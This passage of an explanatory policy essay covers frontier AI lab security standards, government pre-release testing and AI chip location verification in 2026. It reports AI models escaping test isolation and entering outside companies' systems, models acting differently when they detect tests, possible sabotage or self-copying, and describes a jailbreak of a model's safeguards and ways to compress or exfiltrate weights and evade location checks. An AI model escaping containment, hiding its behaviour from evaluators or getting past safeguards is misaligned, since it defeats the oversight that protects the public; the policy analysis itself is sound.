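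Each enclave must also fit in a single facility. A lab that trains one model across several sites might have to carry data between them on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible. Even investigating a suspected break-in can slow a lab down, because containing an intrusion can mean losing valuable compute time, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

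A lab couldn't sell access to a model that existed only on the isolated network, because that network has no connection to the public. The draft is meant mainly for labs close to automating AI research, when a lab may earn more from using its best models for internal research than from selling access to them. A lab that still depends on subscriptions would find level five much harder to accept.

### A limit on outgoing data

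One barrier in the draft standard is a hardware cap on how much data can leave the enclave. It works because weights are enormous and text is small. Take a model of one trillion parameters, as engineers call the individual numbers in the weights, with each parameter stored in two bytes. The weights fill 2 trillion bytes, which is 2 terabytes or 2,000 gigabytes. If the cap is 1 gigabyte a day, copying them takes

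2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte a day = 2,000 days,

or about five and a half years. A gigabyte still has room for more than 100 million words, far more than a research team could read in a day. Compression weakens the cap: Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that attackers could shrink weights by 16 to 100 times, which would reduce the 2,000 days to somewhere between 125 and 20.

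Paying customers are a bigger difficulty, because the cap can't be lower than the amount of text they receive. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day. At that rate, a thief could take the 2 terabytes in two days. A reader of the paper objected that a thief using the entire connection would make every customer request fail, and that somebody would surely notice this within a day. A more careful thief who used 1% of the traffic would need 200 days, so with customers online the cap mainly gives the lab time to catch the thief.

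The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such caps. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to live with, and others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They may have been thinking of different models, since a cap gives strong protection to a model that only the lab's own researchers use and much weaker protection to one with millions of customers. Anthropic has still adopted upload limits, according to the researcher Roy Rinberg.

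### Keeping models in

A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of model weights equally whether a spy or the model itself is sending them out. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat, because it might sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere. They say the defences against it overlap substantially with those against foreign states, although their first draft contains nothing designed only for misbehaving AI. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, appeals to both the caution and racing camps within a few lines. It first refers to a "safe future" that depends on containing frontier AI, then to the need to maintain national competitiveness.

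In 2026 the danger from models became much less hypothetical. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

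In October, 420 scientists responded with *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They accept that the models behaved badly, which is a problem of alignment (getting AI to act as its makers intend), and that the labs had neglected ordinary security. They call for work on both problems and ask labs to keep models with hacking abilities off the internet by default for now.

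AI labs have taken some steps to isolate their systems. In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Isolating a test system limits what a misbehaving model can reach and makes the system harder for foreign hackers to break into.

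The overlap is only partial, however. Under the 1-gigabyte cap, copying out 2 terabytes of weights would take years, but the cap would hardly hinder a model from attacking another company, since an attack needs very little data. To prevent that, the lab has to cut the connection. Background checks on engineers may keep out spies but do nothing about a model that misbehaves by itself. The draft standard's building requirements depend on whether a lab wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys or also sabotage, the theft of methods and misbehaving AI. A lab that chose the narrower aim would satisfy many hawks but give cautious people less than they might have assumed.

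### Who bears the delay

Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. A company suffers only a fraction of the harm when a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and a lab that slows itself down with strict security loses ground to other American labs that don't.

If a security rule bound every American lab, none would fall behind the others by complying, but all of them would slow down relative to China. Supporters of racing might accept this delay for a few crucial models and resist it for the rest. Supporters of caution could welcome it, or at least not mind it.

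Nevo proposes building the tools for level five now and deciding later whether to use them, because having the option does not itself slow AI down. This suits both camps for now, but it leaves open the decisive choice of when the strict rules begin. The draft standard lets each lab set its own threshold for which models need level five, and a lab in a close race would have a strong incentive to set it high. Switching level five on would also take six months, which is a long time if American models are only several months ahead, as Anthropic roughly estimates.

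OpenAI has asked governments to require developers to secure their systems. The request may be sincere, and a compulsory standard would also stop less careful rivals from undercutting it. Security firms stand to gain more directly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) recommends public investment in measures that no single lab can justify commercially, as well as new standards for testing and auditing labs. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from its advice. That puts Irregular in the position of Yandle's bootleggers. The paper's first priority, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, has less obvious commercial value to the company.

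Strict vetting could slow the labs too if it kept out foreign researchers. According to an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lets agencies help willing companies vet personnel. The article argues that this help would be particularly valuable for keeping foreign employees in AI work. Excluding them would protect some secrets, but American labs would lose some of the people whose work they need to protect.

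### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The measures that keep spies out of a lab can also keep out people who might criticise it. An outside evaluator can query a model remotely, but studying its inner workings requires direct access to the weights. Under the draft standard, that means working in the enclave, where only signed programs run and visitors without the top clearance need an escort at all times. Independent evaluators can still work there, but only if the lab, or somebody with power over it, wants them there.

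A programme to catch insiders who might leak may also flag whistleblowers. The federal guidance that the draft standard builds on mentions "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues as warning signs, and someone who has spent months telling managers that a model is dangerous could easily fit that description. The draft also provides for restrictions that continue after an employee with sensitive access has left. A lab could exempt reports to a regulator or another named body, which would let staff report dangers without passing anything to a spy, but it has to write that exemption into its rules.

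Labs can keep their weights secret and still disclose their failures. The scientists' letter proposes that labs cut their most capable hacking models off from the internet and report every containment failure to an international body, which would eventually make it public. The delay is sensible, since immediate publication might show attackers a hole that the lab had not yet closed.

The government has tended towards secrecy. After the summer's incidents, the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

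*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes a way to combine security with outside oversight. The government would set hazard levels for AI, as it does for nuclear sites, and station independent examiners inside the companies. The design borrows from federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. Examiners who passed the same checks as employees would add little risk of espionage, and companies that hid known dangers would face penalties. Whether the public learned anything would depend on what the examiners could publish.

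Some people on the racing side also want more visibility into AI labs. In July 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supported partnerships to protect labs from foreign theft but complained of a loophole: the government may not know what the most capable models can do, because companies have only just finished training them and have not announced them. The institute mainly wants the government to have this information, while a cautious person would usually want independent researchers to have it too.

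### How much control the government gains

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, November 30, 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Nevo's two reasons support their argument. First, if companies bear only part of the harm from a theft and lose customers by preventing it, they will keep spending too little on security, however patriotic their managers are. Second, the most capable attackers are foreign governments, and nobody expects a private company in any other industry that matters to defence to fight a foreign government alone.

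Critics had been objecting to this way of thinking since the summer. In June, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that the question of who may use frontier models was moving quietly from open politics into national security, where fewer people have a say. It cited an export control directive as evidence of the control Washington can exert over any AI lab. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how government action that same month took two of America's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days. A government that also guarded the labs, vetted their staff and owned their buildings would have much more power over them.

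Feldman and colleagues could reply that a duty to protect a lab does not give the government a right to run it. For example, the government protects airports without choosing where the planes go. It is easier to separate protection from control when officials give advice, intelligence and help with vetting to companies that ask for it, as the June memorandum provides, than in Nevo's government-owned data centres, where a lab that disagreed with officials might have nowhere else to put its best model.

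More government control would not necessarily favour racing or caution. Officials who ran the buildings could stop a dangerous training run, or speed one up and classify the evidence that it was dangerous. Cautious people who support government security because they distrust the companies assume the government will be more careful, while hawks who support it to win the race assume the government will be at least as fast. RAND's five security levels don't help assess either assumption, since most of its analysis of state attackers concerns foreign spies working in secret. RAND does warn that weights will be much harder for labs to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

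## Government testing of AI models for biological and cyber risk

Officials need to know what a model can do before they can judge whether it is worth guarding or too dangerous to release. The company that trained it finds out first and has a financial interest in the answer, so both camps have reason to want the government to run its own tests. Supporters of racing want to know what American models can do and how far ahead they are, while supporters of caution want someone other than the developer to check for dangers before the public gets the model.

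### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The main American testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements with developers in August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let it examine major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests. President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI was in force at the time. Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but his administration kept the institute and turned it into CAISI that June.

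CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five, not including Meta. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, lists both voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the aims.

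By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models. The announcement contains no results, so the figure shows little beyond how much testing the centre has done.

The same test can measure danger and competitive strength. A score for hacking ability shows a cautious official how much harm a model could do, and shows a hawk how strong America's tools are. CAISI's mission also includes comparing American models with Chinese ones. These comparisons can help buyers avoid unsafe products, but they serve racing more than caution because they mostly help the US government work out which country is ahead. None of the five developers is Chinese, so CAISI can't expect a Chinese lab to delay a release or fix a fault.

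### From access to result

Pre-release testing begins when the developer gives evaluators access to the unreleased model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic goes further and promises government evaluators a significant amount of compute and technical staff to work alongside them. This should improve the tests, but it leaves the evaluators relying on the company they are assessing.

Developers often reduce or remove a model's safeguards before these tests, because a refusal would show only that the safeguards worked that time. Evaluators want to know what the model could do if somebody stole its weights or persuaded it not to refuse. They can test the safeguards separately by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to get round them. Officials need both results, because a powerful model that almost never helps attackers might be safer to release than a weaker one that helps anybody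 who asks.

Cyber tests are difficult because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic treats a request to find software flaws as ambiguous, since defenders make such requests every day. But it treats a request to build a chain of exploits (code that uses one flaw after another to break in) as clearly harmful. In biology, evaluators want to know whether a model could help someone with little training do work that would otherwise need an expert. They can ask the model written questions, but a correct answer doesn't show that a beginner could follow it in a laboratory.

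Some of the work takes place in classified settings. This makes sense for weapons in particular, because the people who best know which details an attacker would be missing can't discuss them elsewhere. Experts from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

The evaluators report their findings to the developer and the government, and the developer decides what to change. No federal law requires anyone to evaluate a model's risks before release, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* noted on December 4, 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wants Congress to require these evaluations.

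### Measuring how much a model helps

A fair test of biological risk needs a comparison group, because beginners can also learn from textbooks and videos. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of this sort, in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks.

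That result is reassuring but weaker than it sounds, since a trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect. Suppose that two groups of about 76 people attempt a task at which roughly half succeed. By the usual statistical standard, a gap between the groups counts as significant only if it exceeds

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 76 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 76) ≈ 0.16,

or 16 percentage points. If AI raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, the trial would probably not detect it, yet such an increase could matter a great deal if many people were trying to make a pathogen.

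The trial also used models from mid-2025, and AI labs have released much stronger ones since. Laboratory work is slow, so experiments that depend on it will tend to produce results about models that are already out of date. A supporter of racing can fairly cite the trial against claims that chatbots were turning amateurs into bioweapon makers in 2025, but it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

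Cyber tests are quicker, because a computer can check whether an attack works. A dispute in June 2026 produced an unusually well-documented test. Anthropic had just released two versions of its strongest model at the time. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as little more than asking the model to read a program and fix any flaws in it.

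Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. All eight models that Anthropic lists could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, even its own small and older Haiku 4.5. The biology trial's standard was how much the AI adds to what people could already do. By that standard, the Amazon method gave attackers almost nothing.

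Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. A method that gets a harmless result from one program might get a worse one from another, and comparisons on a few known flaws can't rule that out. But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested its safeguards before and after Anthropic strengthened them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The company has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners, that the industry score jailbreaks on four criteria:

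- how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily somebody else could find it.

If Anthropic's description is right, the Amazon method would score low on added danger but probably high on ease, since asking a model to fix a program takes no special skill. A government that looked mainly at ease and a company that looked mainly at added danger could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same report.

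Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. It stops the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. That sounds nearly perfect, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The danger is smaller than this because Anthropic monitors for misuse and expects whatever gets through to be too vague to help an attacker. The stricter classifier also interrupts more people doing ordinary programming, a drawback that supporters of racing would notice.

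### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, a week before Anthropic released the two models. The order's opening section promises both security and "global AI dominance" and attributes America's lead partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation.

The White House text gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA designates a model that scores above a threshold on the benchmarks as a covered frontier model. Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early.

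The government's window of up to 30 days comes before release to those partners, though press accounts often describe it as a period before public release. The order does not fix any interval between the partners' access and the public's. Early access is meant to let defenders such as hospitals, banks and utilities use the model to find and repair holes in their own systems before criminals have the same tool. A separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, would confirm the flaws people found and coordinate the distribution of fixes.

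This part of the order gives both camps something they want, with little downside for either. American companies become harder to attack, and careful users get a dangerous tool before others do. A supporter of racing may even prefer a short delay to a disaster that turns the public against AI.

The order's testing provisions cover only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at biology would not be a covered frontier model, even if it could help a terrorist. CAISI can still test for biological risk under its own agreements with the five developers, but those agreements are also voluntary.

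The Congressional Research Service identifies several ways the scheme could fall short. A major developer might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks. Federal computers would also accumulate information about models and cyber threats, giving foreign spies more reason to attack them. The order came with no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for any to run the clearinghouse in 2027.

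The order's clause against mandatory licences limits only one section of the order, and a later section preserves the powers agencies already have by law. Licensing therefore remains possible under existing law, such as the Commerce Department's authority to require licences for exports.

### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

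The order about foreigners therefore had the same effect as a recall. This would probably happen to any AI product with many users whose identities the company knows only loosely, whereas a lab that sold only to a few vetted American firms could comply and keep selling. On June 26, the government let some American companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

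On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models (*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Cyber Security News, 2026). This confirms that the company had needed one. Lutnick also announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (*Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Enterprise AI World).

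Official testing did not stop Fable's release. In the weeks before the launch, testers from the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic itself spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Within days of the release, a single report from another company's researchers led to a shutdown. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence.

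People disagreed about the motive for the decision. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some saw it as a punishment. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic, arguing that it kept advertising its product as a weapon and should have expected some government to believe it.

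Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, could not tell whether the order was a legal vendetta or extreme hawkishness. He found it absurd that a government that favoured selling advanced chips to China would ban the British from using America's best models. He also guessed that some people who fear a catastrophe from AI might welcome the order because it could slow development. A hawk could have supported it too, to keep a cyber weapon from foreigners, although the AI critic Gary Marcus warned that it might send Chinese-born researchers home.

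### A voluntary scheme that may work as a licence

OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the end of June, after the government asked it to (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded from what had happened to Fable and GPT-5.6 that the supposedly voluntary order was establishing "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

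A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework the order called for was final but would not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day, officials went through it with more than ten companies in a closed meeting. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the result as a soft compliance system, according to an account of the meeting in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). In her view, a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

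Conner, writing for the legal publication Lawfare in October, also called the scheme a de facto licensing system. One of his open questions was whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

The argument is persuasive about June, when Anthropic legally needed a licence and Lutnick used the word "approve". It is less certain that the voluntary framework itself works like licensing, because Commerce acted under export law against one company, while OpenAI received a request. A company could only find out whether participation is really voluntary by refusing, and few will want to after seeing what happened to Fable. The threat of an export order can make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice, even if no order is issued.

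Applicants under a normal licensing system would at least know what they had to prove. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask which criteria it used to assess models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Supporters of racing could object to the present arrangement because it brings the uncertainty of licensing, which investors dislike, and supporters of caution could object because they cannot rely on officials to use the power to block releases when a model is dangerous.

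### What a delay would achieve

Of the settings that decide how a testing policy is classified, the camps disagree most openly about whether a bad result can delay a release. If American labs are six months ahead of Chinese ones, a 30-day delay need not use up a sixth of that lead, because a lab can use the model internally and keep training its successor while it waits. The lab loses sales and customer feedback, but this slows its research only if it needs the money or feedback soon.

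A delay before release protects the public from misuse by customers, but it gives cautious people less than they might expect because it does nothing about harm that a model causes before release, whether inside the lab or outside it. In the summer of 2026, for example, models broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would require independent testing before a company uses a system internally as well as before it deploys one, and would ban the most dangerous systems. A supporter of racing who could accept a delayed launch would find this proposal much harder to accept, because a lab would have to pass the test before using its best model to help build the next one.

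The companies' preferences do not fit neatly into either camp. According to 高, OpenAI wants a single national standard to replace state laws, while Anthropic would accept federal power to block a release but opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something as strong. Google proposes an industry-backed body, under federal supervision, to check voluntary safety audits. Late that September, all three, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

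A developer that publishes an open model's weights cannot take them back, and anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards. Commerce was able to have Fable switched off by letter because Anthropic ran it on computers it controlled. The letter would not have worked if the weights had been public. A cautious government would therefore test open models first, but the White House plan exempts them (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Companies that favour open models, such as Nvidia and Meta, say that they spread innovation and improve security, and that restricting them would leave the market to a few closed labs. Those are respectable arguments for having open models, but they don't explain why the government shouldn't test them.

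### Testing for loss of control

Executive Order 14409 does not mention the risk that a model might escape human control. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as getting models to follow human values, to security against outside threats. A presidential memorandum issued three days later requires AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable", but the government has not made this a condition for models that others use.

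A model needs hacking skill to break out of a well-built test environment, so a high score on a cyber test is a warning that it might be able to. The score does not indicate whether the model would try. To learn that, evaluators have to give it a task and an opportunity to break out, and see whether it stays within the limits they set. Even then, the model may behave better if it detects signs of a test.

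Adding tests for loss of control would do little to slow racing as long as the results were only advisory, and a military that plans to rely on AI has its own reasons to want them. But the results could be harder to act on than those of hacking tests, which usually have a practical remedy, such as better safeguards or a few weeks' head start for defenders. If a model sometimes ignores its instructions, the developer may have to retrain it without knowing whether retraining will work. Officials who found this problem would have to choose between holding back a leading American model and ignoring their own evidence, a choice the government can avoid by leaving the test out.

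### Secret tests and secret rules

Most cautious people accept that publishing everything would be a mistake. A detailed report on how a model helped design an attack would help the next attacker, and developers could train their models on published test questions. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but keeps the benchmarking classified.

Keeping the rules secret is harder to defend than keeping the details of the tests secret, because the government can withhold those details and still publish the rules. According to CBS News, the White House framework was still unpublished on September 10, by which time the large companies had seen it. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to release it, and developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview (Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is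 an incumbent advantage*). Companies that know the rules can prepare for them and others cannot, so secrecy favors the companies that know them, much as the Sunday sales ban favored Yandle's bootleggers, whether or not anyone intended it.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether testing changes anything. CAISI could help by publishing the date of each evaluation, the kinds of risk it tested for and whether the developer fixed the problems it found. Attackers would learn very little from this. Supporters of racing might reasonably object that publishing these details for unreleased models would reveal America's progress to China, but the objection is weak for models that Chinese customers can already use through fraudulent accounts.

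### Testers who also want to use the models

An agency that gets a powerful hacking model before almost anybody else could also use it, not just test it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order has agencies assess how models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations. The NSA, which decides which models count as covered, is a spy agency. The June memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

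Suppose NSA testers use an unreleased model to find a flaw in software that both American hospitals and a foreign military rely on. If they report it to the clearinghouse, both the hospitals and the foreign military can fix it. If they don't, the agency gains a way into the military's computers, but the hospitals stay exposed until somebody else finds the flaw, perhaps with the same model after its release. The order does not require the agency to report it. A supporter of racing might count the secret as a benefit of early access, while a cautious person would want strict rules about which flaws the agency may keep secret.

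Operational use could also distort the tests. An agency that depends on a model has a reason not to find it unsafe, and a developer that objects to some military uses has a reason not to hand over a copy without safeguards. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, began when it asked for exemptions covering autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Separate teams for testing and operations would help, as would an agreement that evaluators delete their copy after testing. The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use but leaves the details to the framework, so a developer that was not at the August meeting cannot look up what the government may do with its model during the 30 days.

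## Verifying where AI chips are

American officials can try to keep smuggled chips from reaching Chinese labs, even though they cannot test models that those labs train in secret. To do this, they need to know where exported chips go after the sale. Location verification could provide that information, which nobody reliably has now. Supporters of racing want it because smuggled chips shrink the American lead. Supporters of caution may want the lead for the extra time it could provide, and some also want a record of where the world's computing power is, in case governments ever agree to limit AI.

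### How many chips go missing

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that AI chips had been diverted, and noted that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

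*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips ended up. In the company's 2025 financial year, customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18% of revenue, while shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. Nvidia said that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing. This practice is normal and is not evidence of smuggling, but it means that sales records are weak evidence of where the chips are.

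In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang writes that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He believes that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. He also does not believe that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company at the centre of recent press reports, was diverting chips, though he promises to keep investigating. These statements are about what Nvidia believed, so they could be true even if many chips were diverted to China.

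The most careful public estimate of chip diversion is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power relative to Nvidia's H100. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Since much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI puts the true total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90% confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

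Court cases provide firmer but narrower evidence. An indictment of March 2026 concerned servers from Super Micro, an American company that builds computers around Nvidia's chips. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites $2.5 billion in smuggled chip sales to rebut Huang's earlier denials. At the prices implied by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's estimate for 2024 (140,000 chips for $5–7 billion), that sum would buy 50,000 to 70,000 chips. This is very roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's median, so prosecutors have probably seen only a small part of the trade.

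### How a ping bounds a distance

The leading method of location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A ping is a short message that one computer sends another to see how quickly it answers. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds inside.
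3. The signed reply travels back, and the landmark records how long the whole exchange took.
4. The landmark checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.

The number is random, so a cheater can't prepare the reply in advance. The reply also needs the chip's own signature, so another machine close to the landmark can't answer in its place. A smuggler could put a relay in Singapore, but it would have to forward the challenge to the real chip and wait for the signature, which takes as long as asking the chip directly.

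Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies within *t* milliseconds is at a distance of at most

*d* = 150 km × *t*.

Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so in practice the distance is closer to 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time. The vacuum figure is safer for enforcement because someone trying to cheat could send the signal part of the way by radio.

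Suppose an export licence names a data centre in Singapore, and the chip responds to a Singapore landmark within 15 milliseconds. The chip is then no more than 150 × 15 = 2,250 km from the landmark. This rules out Shenzhen, a centre of the Chinese electronics trade roughly 2,600 km from Singapore. A round trip to Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds in a vacuum, and about 26 through fibre.

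The same reply does not rule out all of China. Sanya, on the southern island of Hainan, is only about 2,000 km from Singapore, so excluding it means lowering the limit to about 13 milliseconds. A chip that is really in Singapore should answer a landmark in the same city much faster than that. The limit is harder to meet in Seoul, where it has to be close to 2 milliseconds because the nearest Chinese coast is only about 350 km away. Regulators would therefore need landmarks fairly close to most large customers, particularly in countries near China.

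Satellite navigation is poorly suited to verifying where chips are. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of data centres and are easy to fake. Pings are much less precise, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges them precise enough to enforce export controls, which depend on the country a chip is in. Pings also protect customers, because they don't give the landmark a chip's exact position or the data it is processing.

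### Slow, silent and stolen

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. A chip in Malaysia with a poor connection might take 30 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, and so might a chip in Shenzhen with a good connection. The time the chip spends computing its signature also adds to the delay. Landmarks can reduce the effect of temporary congestion by repeating the test and keeping the fastest result, but some chips that are where their owners say they are will still fail.

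A stolen key is more serious, because anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can load it onto an ordinary computer in Singapore, which will then answer location checks as if it were the chip, while the real chip is in Shenzhen. If every chip has its own key, a thief who takes chips apart in a laboratory must repeat the work for each one, which may cost more than the chip is worth. But a software flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line would defeat the system much more cheaply.

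Smugglers can also keep a chip permanently offline, where it can still train models but won't respond to the landmark. Chips that haven't been smuggled can also fail to respond. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that pings offer limited visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The most secure data centres may also keep their chips on isolated networks, as the draft standard for level-five security requires for a lab's most valuable models.

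Suppose regulators track a million chips, smugglers divert 5,000 of them in a month, and 2% of the others go silent for innocent reasons such as repairs. Inspectors would have about 25,000 silent chips to investigate, of which only one in five had been smuggled. They would do better to look for clusters of silent chips, because a repair usually takes a few chips offline while a smuggled shipment might contain a thousand.

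Pings would also do little about the chips already in China. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update (firmware is the basic software that runs a device), since the chips already have the necessary hardware. That makes it easy to cover honest customers, but buyers of smuggled chips have good reason not to install the update.

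A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. In its criticism of the Chip Security Act, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that a chip in a Singapore server could belong to a Google or Microsoft cloud region, or to a Chinese shell company training a model. Renting chips abroad is a separate way around the controls that location checks don't prevent.

### Inspections and promises

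The most thorough comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, which CSET, a Georgetown research centre, published in September 2026. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judged the methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were, and concluded that the best system would use pings to produce leads and physical inspections to follow them up.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
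|---|---|---|
| Ping | The chip is within a certain distance of a landmark | Silence and slow replies are ambiguous |
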